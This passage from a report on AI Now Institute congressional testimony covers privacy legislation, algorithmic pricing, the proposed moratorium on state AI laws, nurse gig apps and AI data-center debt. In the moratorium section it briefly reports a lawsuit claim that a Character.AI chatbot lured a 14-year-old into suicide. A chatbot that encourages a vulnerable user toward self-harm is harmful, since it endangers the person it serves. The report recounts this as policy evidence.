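- a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data;
- outright bans on a few practices, such as advertising targeted at children and software that claims to read people's emotions.

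In later answers to written questions, she added that a company accused of discrimination should have to prove that its system does not discriminate. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked about his proposal for a new commission on digital platforms, she preferred to give existing agencies more money, which fits her argument against starting over.

Some of her requests were already out of date. She described the opt-out from automated decisions as part of APRA's "latest text", but cited the April draft. The House sponsors had removed that right in June, along with the sections on discrimination and impact assessments, to try to win Republican votes.

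Her main example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that continuously takes screenshots of whatever a person does on their computer. A security researcher had shown that malware could easily extract the whole record. Kak said a strong data minimization rule would have "nipped this in the bud". That is doubtful, because Recall kept the screenshots on the user's own computer and Microsoft did not collect them. Public criticism had also already led the company to postpone the feature, which it released in 2025 with better security and only for users who turn it on. The example supports her case for a security review before release better than it supports limits on collection. (Her written statement also calls OpenAI's Sora a chatbot that can detect emotions. Sora generates video, and she probably meant GPT-4o, a model that could talk.)

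Her prediction about advertising has held up better. She told the senators that because AI was so expensive to run, companies would probably return to advertising based on personal data. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see, except in a few places with stricter privacy rules, including the European Union. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026.

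### Objections from senators and small companies

The most detailed objections came from Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, which represents small app developers. He also wanted a federal privacy law, but he thought APRA would hurt the small businesses it exempted. Reed feared that these businesses would also lose the benefit of preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, and would have to comply with 19 different state privacy laws. He said that having to ask each customer which state they live in is "soul crushing" for a small shop. He also worried about lawsuits by individuals, because a small company might pay a $50,000 demand to avoid spending $150,000 fighting it.

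In a written answer, Kak called it "disingenuous" to say that privacy law hurts small firms, because APRA and the ADPPA adjusted their requirements to a company's size. But Reed wanted the federal requirements to cover his members, with an easier way to comply, and had not complained that they were too heavy. Kak's answer also did not address the state laws. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, cited an estimate that businesses could face $239 billion a year in compliance costs without a federal law. At this hearing, the cost of compliance was largely an argument for a federal law overriding state laws.

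Reed's second objection was that APRA forbade all data processing except for listed purposes. He argued that the purpose of data often changes after collection, because AI finds patterns that nobody was looking for. A shop might later learn from its bookkeeping records that it buys stock at the wrong time, and a state can use data on nutrition and internet access to see whose health is at risk. Reed wanted a law that allows processing except where it is likely to cause concrete harm.

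Kak wanted companies to use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary", which could allow much medical research but less open-ended exploration. She would accept that loss because people seldom learn how a company has used their data, so they cannot easily show harm. Reed's own written statement mentions the "elusiveness of defining privacy harms", a serious problem for a law that depends on proving them. Kak's position also had a gap, because she could not say how often AI models expose people's data unnecessarily. When Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked her, she answered, "we do not know", and blamed the lack of disclosure rules.

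Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, objected to APRA more fundamentally. He said it gave the FTC too much power, regulated algorithms "under the guise of civil rights", and would benefit giant companies at the expense of small ones. Like Kak, he suspected that large companies welcome new regulation because they can influence it and afford to comply. He concluded that Congress should regulate less and give individuals control over their own data. Kak, responding to similar suggestions, said that control based on consent had already failed because few people can judge what a company might do with their data years later.

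Her 2023 testimony contains some evidence for this, although she presented it as a success. Walmart had reported 2,542 requests to delete personal data under California's privacy law. That is very few for a retailer of its size, which suggests that most people never use such rights.

### What became of the privacy bills

APRA was already failing when Kak testified. Two weeks earlier, McMorris Rodgers had canceled a committee vote on it at the last minute, after House Republican leaders objected. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

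The next attempt came from Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, whose SECURE Data Act had a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing on SECURE Data*). It too will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

States went further. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, lets companies collect only the personal data reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer has requested, a limit close to Kak's proposal. The FTC also revised its children's privacy rule in 2025 to forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, the practice at issue in the Alexa case.

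Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, a narrower bill that Cruz had promoted at the 2024 hearing. The act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them. Kak had told Cruz in a written answer that she supported the bill's aim, but that Congress still needed to pass a general privacy law.

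### Law and enforcement on algorithmic pricing

Pricing algorithms have led to more legal action, mostly under older laws. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, accusing it of helping landlords share private data and align their prices. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of competitors' nonpublic data. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The case supports AI Now's view that agencies can use existing law against new technology, at least where competitors pool private data.

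A federal appeals court showed the limits of that law in August 2025, when it ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The court did so because the customers had not accused the hotels of sharing confidential data through the software or of agreeing to follow its recommendations. Klobuchar reintroduced her bill in 2025, but it has not become law. It also focuses on shared data, so it would not clearly apply to the two gas stations.

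New York became the first state to ban software that coordinates rents among landlords, in a law signed in October 2025. California made it illegal, from January 2026, to pressure a business into adopting prices that a shared algorithm recommends. New York still allows sellers to set prices by algorithm using a customer's personal data, but since November 2025 most sellers that do this must say so next to the price.

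## 2025 to 2026: testimony on state AI laws and AI company debt

In 2024, small companies argued for a federal privacy law by complaining that state laws conflicted. The next year, House Republicans proposed blocking state AI laws before writing federal ones. On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on states and cities enforcing their AI laws. Kak testified against the moratorium to one of the committee's subcommittees on May 21, and the full House passed the bill the next day.

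### Kak's case against the moratorium

Kak argued that federal AI law was minimal, so a ban on state laws would remove most of the protection people had. She also thought the state laws were narrower than critics suggested. In the official hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she said that about half of the AI bills proposed in the states dealt with deepfakes. Many others required companies to tell people when AI affected them in health care, education or employment. Without such laws, people would have to rely on lawsuits, which are slow and expensive and begin only after the harm has occurred.

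Kak's main example was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She told the committee that the chatbot had lured him into suicide, as his mother claimed in a lawsuit that no court had decided. The company settled the case in January 2026. The moratorium would probably not have stopped the suit, because it relied on general laws such as product liability. The example is therefore better evidence for Kak's point that lawsuits come too late than for her point that people would lose protection.

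The same is true of some of her other examples. Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025) reports her argument that traditional consumer law cannot address every AI-specific harm. She illustrated this with Amazon's stored Alexa recordings, but the FTC had brought that case under existing federal law. She also cited the Arkansas home-care algorithm and a Michigan system that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. State governments ran both systems, so these cases show a need for rules but give little reason to trust states to write them.

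### The case for stopping the states

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the moratorium. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he counted over 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in less than five months. He asked the committee to imagine someone in a dorm room who wants to build an AI application and faces hundreds of different definitions, duties and liabilities. At the hearing, he added that state bills defined even "artificial intelligence" differently.

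His best evidence came from Colorado, which in 2024 passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it but warned of a "complex compliance regime", and later endorsed a federal moratorium. Kak replied that the law mainly required disclosures and impact assessments, which she called common sense. But Colorado's legislature postponed the law that August, before it took effect.

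The 1,000 bills are weaker evidence, since most bills never become law. In an article that the AI Now Institute reposted as *Trump's Big Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry*, Kak argued that the broadest laws states had passed, in California and Colorado, were mostly about transparency. Other states had targeted specific abuses, such as AI-generated sexual images. No one at the hearing knew what the state laws would cost, either. When a member asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, which also supported the moratorium, he could offer only an estimate of 330,000 euros for complying with one part of the European Union's AI Act.

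Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI, defended the moratorium most directly. He denied that it was a gift to the largest technology companies, saying that they could afford to comply with many state laws but "two innovators in a garage" could not. His argument is plausible, and Marc Bhargava, an investor on the panel, described the same problem from his own start-up. But Kak pointed out that small businesses also buy AI products, so they need protection from sellers who exaggerate what those products can do.

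Obernolte said he wanted the ban to last "months, not years", and that ten years would push everyone to negotiate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business, but expected the ban to give companies less reason to accept a federal law, because it would already protect them from state ones. One of Thierer's precedents supports her concern. Congress passed a temporary ban on certain internet taxes in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016.

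### What the bill would have blocked

Obernolte told critics to "read the freaking bill", which he said left general consumer protection laws in force. He was largely right about this. The bill barred states and localities from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, but it exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. A state attorney general could still have sued a chatbot company for fraud, without waiting for individual customers to sue. Kak's claim that the moratorium would "wipe the slate clean" was therefore too strong.

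The exception would not have saved the laws Kak was defending, which were written specifically for AI, such as those requiring a company to disclose that a customer is talking to a machine. It was also unclear how the exception would have applied to some products, such as companion chatbots, that have no obvious equivalent without AI. Courts would have had to decide what counted as comparable, and the lawsuits would have hurt small firms too.

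The bill covered much more than chatbots, because its definition of automated decision systems included software that produces a score or recommendation. In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress, civil rights and consumer groups called this scope "sweeping".

Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, described how New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition in ways that a local ordinance did not allow. Heather, who supported the moratorium, answered that this was a failure of enforcement, not a problem with AI. Heather overlooked that the moratorium might have stopped the city from enforcing the ordinance, because the ordinance dealt specifically with facial recognition.

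Some critics also overstated what the bill would do. Williams and Winters (2025) wrote in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* that it would ban states from passing new AI laws. The bill banned only enforcement, although few legislatures would pass a law that nobody could enforce for ten years.

### The Senate vote and what followed

Senators rewrote the moratorium to tie it to federal broadband money, then negotiated over a five-year version. As the bill advanced, Kak said in an interview that its message was "unconscionable on any timescale" (AI Now Institute, *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

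Kak had asked for this result, but she was one of many opponents of the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against it, and several Republican senators and governors objected to it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the five-year version, withdrew her support and led the effort to remove the moratorium.

The debate continued after the lopsided vote. Thierer testified before a House subcommittee again in September and urged Congress to act "promptly" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). On December 10, Branch (2025), testifying for the consumer group Public Citizen, told another House committee that the pressure to override state AI laws continued.

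The next day President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he also threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states and asked for a proposal for federal legislation. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding state AI laws by December 2026, so states can still enforce them unless a court stops them.

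### Wells on gig work in nursing

AI Now's next two appearances in Congress came in the same week of June 2026. On June 9 Katie J. Wells testified to a House labor subcommittee about gig platforms for nurses, the apps through which hospitals and nursing homes hire staff for single shifts. In 2024 she and Funda Ustek Spilda had published a study of these platforms based on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants. On some apps, workers bid against one another for shifts, which pushes pay down. Nurses also arrived at unfamiliar workplaces with little or no introduction, a risk for both them and their patients. The sample is too small to establish how common these problems are, though the interviews can show how they arise.

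### How West connected data centers to pensions

On June 11, 2026, Sarah Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee that the way AI companies were paying for data centers could harm people who had never invested in them. In her written testimony, she wrote that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. Citing the New York Times, she wrote that they expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year.

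For years these companies had paid for data centers mostly out of their own revenue. The bank Morgan Stanley expected them to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but to generate only half of that in cash, leaving them to raise the rest elsewhere. West reported that large technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley expected over $500 billion in 2026. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2026 figure covers AI-related debt worldwide, not just debt issued by large technology companies.

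Some of this debt is ordinary corporate bonds, which companies sell publicly and report on their balance sheets. West was more worried about private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in May 2026 that private credit lacked transparency and often went to weaker borrowers. Banks also lend to these funds, so the funds' losses could spread to banks.

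The loans often go through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows for a single project. Meta used this kind of arrangement for its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, setting up a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture pays for the building and rents it to Meta, so the debt may not appear on Meta's balance sheet, even though the lenders depend on Meta's rent. West noted that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania had invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund, which connects public employees' retirement savings to the project.

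This example is less alarming than she suggested. Meta earns large profits from advertising, so it could probably keep paying the rent even if its AI products did poorly. The danger is greater when the tenant, like OpenAI, has no other business to cover the rent.

OpenAI is also at the center of West's argument about circular deals, in which AI companies invest in firms that then buy the investors' products. She listed these commitments, among others:

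| Company | What OpenAI agreed to buy or build | Ownership tie that West described |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion of computing | None |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Microsoft owns 26 percent of OpenAI |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services | None |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion of data center use | None |
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts of data centers | Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI |
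| AMD | Several billion dollars of chips | OpenAI can acquire 10 percent of AMD |

When Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends the money on Nvidia's chips, both companies appear to grow before any outside customer has paid for anything. If OpenAI's revenue then falls short, several suppliers may go unpaid at once. Only some of these deals are circular. West describes Oracle's deal as an ordinary purchase, though a very large one for a single customer. The Nvidia figure was less firm than she implied, because the companies had signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages.

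Whether the debt is dangerous depends on future revenue. West cited an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies would need $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030. She acknowledged that their revenue was growing quickly, but said they were charging less than their services cost. In a Bain survey published that month, nearly 40 percent of companies said AI had cut their costs significantly less than expected. West also gave the example of Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. An Uber executive said the expense was getting harder to justify, but the spending also shows how much the company's staff used the tools.

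### What a fall in share prices would do

About 60 percent of Americans own stock, and seven large technology companies make up about a third of the market. Using Federal Reserve research and data, West estimated that consumers would spend about $35 billion less if an AI sell-off erased $1 trillion in market value. She called this "a significant shock to the broader economy", but it would be less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $21 trillion Americans spend each year.

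In her worst case, which is much larger, a crash could destroy over $20 trillion in household wealth, a figure she cited from a report by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center. At the same rate of 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, consumers would spend $700 billion less. That is a drop of a little over 3 percent, enough to contribute to a serious recession.

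West did not make this calculation, and it relies on several assumptions. It treats every lost dollar alike, although wealthy people, who own most stock, tend to cut their spending less for each dollar they lose. It also assumes that people expect the loss to last. It leaves out the layoffs and tighter lending that could follow a crash, which would make the damage worse, and government action, which could reduce the damage.

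She said a loss of $20 trillion would be $3 trillion more than households lost in the 2008 financial crisis. But it would be a smaller share of household wealth, about a ninth today compared with about a quarter then.

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, asked what would happen to families with no money in AI companies. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security* (2026), West replied that they could still be hurt through pension funds, layoffs and a "potential credit freeze".

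She also argued that some harm did not depend on a crash. Wholesale electricity prices near data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years, according to a Bloomberg analysis, though this is the most extreme case and household bills rise by much less than wholesale prices. Employers had blamed AI for 55,000 layoffs in 2025, about 5 percent of the total, but West cautioned that companies have an incentive to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

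### Is a bailout already happening?

West asked Congress to strengthen financial oversight of the industry, investigate federal support for AI companies, relieve the costs households already faced, and rule out a bailout. She did not propose specific limits on borrowing or say what the relief should be.

West said a bailout had "arguably" begun. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had suggested a government backstop for AI investment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, distanced himself from the idea after a public backlash. West thought the industry was getting similar help in other ways, such as federal land for data centers and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which would supply power for Microsoft.

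Most of these measures are better described as subsidies for expansion than as a bailout, which normally means rescuing a company that cannot pay its debts. The reactor loan went to an electricity company, Constellation, which has to repay it. The measures still support West's request for an investigation, because they may encourage companies to build more than they otherwise would and leave the public with part of the risk.

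Warren asked all four witnesses whether they would support bailing out AI companies. West said no, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered, "Goodness no." The other two did not answer directly. One said it was hard to generalize, and the other said he had not seen a specific proposal.

### Rinehart's evidence on productivity

Rinehart and West disagreed more about AI's prospects than about rescuing its investors. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) reviewed studies of workers who use AI. In one study of 5,179 customer support agents, AI increased the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 percent on average, and by about 34 percent for the least experienced agents.

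The gains were smaller for whole companies. In a study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent, but small firms saw no clear benefit. Surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 found average time savings of 2.8 percent and no measurable effect on pay or employment. Much of this research studied tools from 2023 to early 2025, which were far weaker than those available when Rinehart testified, so it may understate current gains.

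He expected larger benefits to take time, because companies have to reorganize their work around a new technology. Electricity began to replace steam power in American factories in the 1890s but did not overtake it until around 1920. He also rejected the idea that the data center boom was fake. Every request to an AI model uses computing power, and companies must build enough capacity for the busiest hours.

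Rinehart's evidence shows that AI is useful, but not that the debt is safe. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, lenders could lose money even if the technology succeeds, because their loans would come due before the revenue arrived. West's argument depends on that timing, and neither witness could say how quickly revenue would grow.

Rinehart asked Congress to prepare for several possible futures and to collect better data, mainly on how AI changes work. West wanted more information about who had lent money to the industry.

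### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

The AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill from Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require the Treasury Department to collect the information West wanted. The department's Office of Financial Research would gather data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and other financial companies on their AI-related loans and investments. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, would then publish a report on how losses could spread and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The bill would not itself limit lending or forbid a bailout.

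West's testimony did not prompt the bill. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026), the senators introduced it before the hearing, and Warren had already asked the Treasury Secretary for a similar inquiry in January. The Treasury had not confirmed that it would carry one out. The bill went to a committee whose Republican chair decides whether it gets a vote, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.
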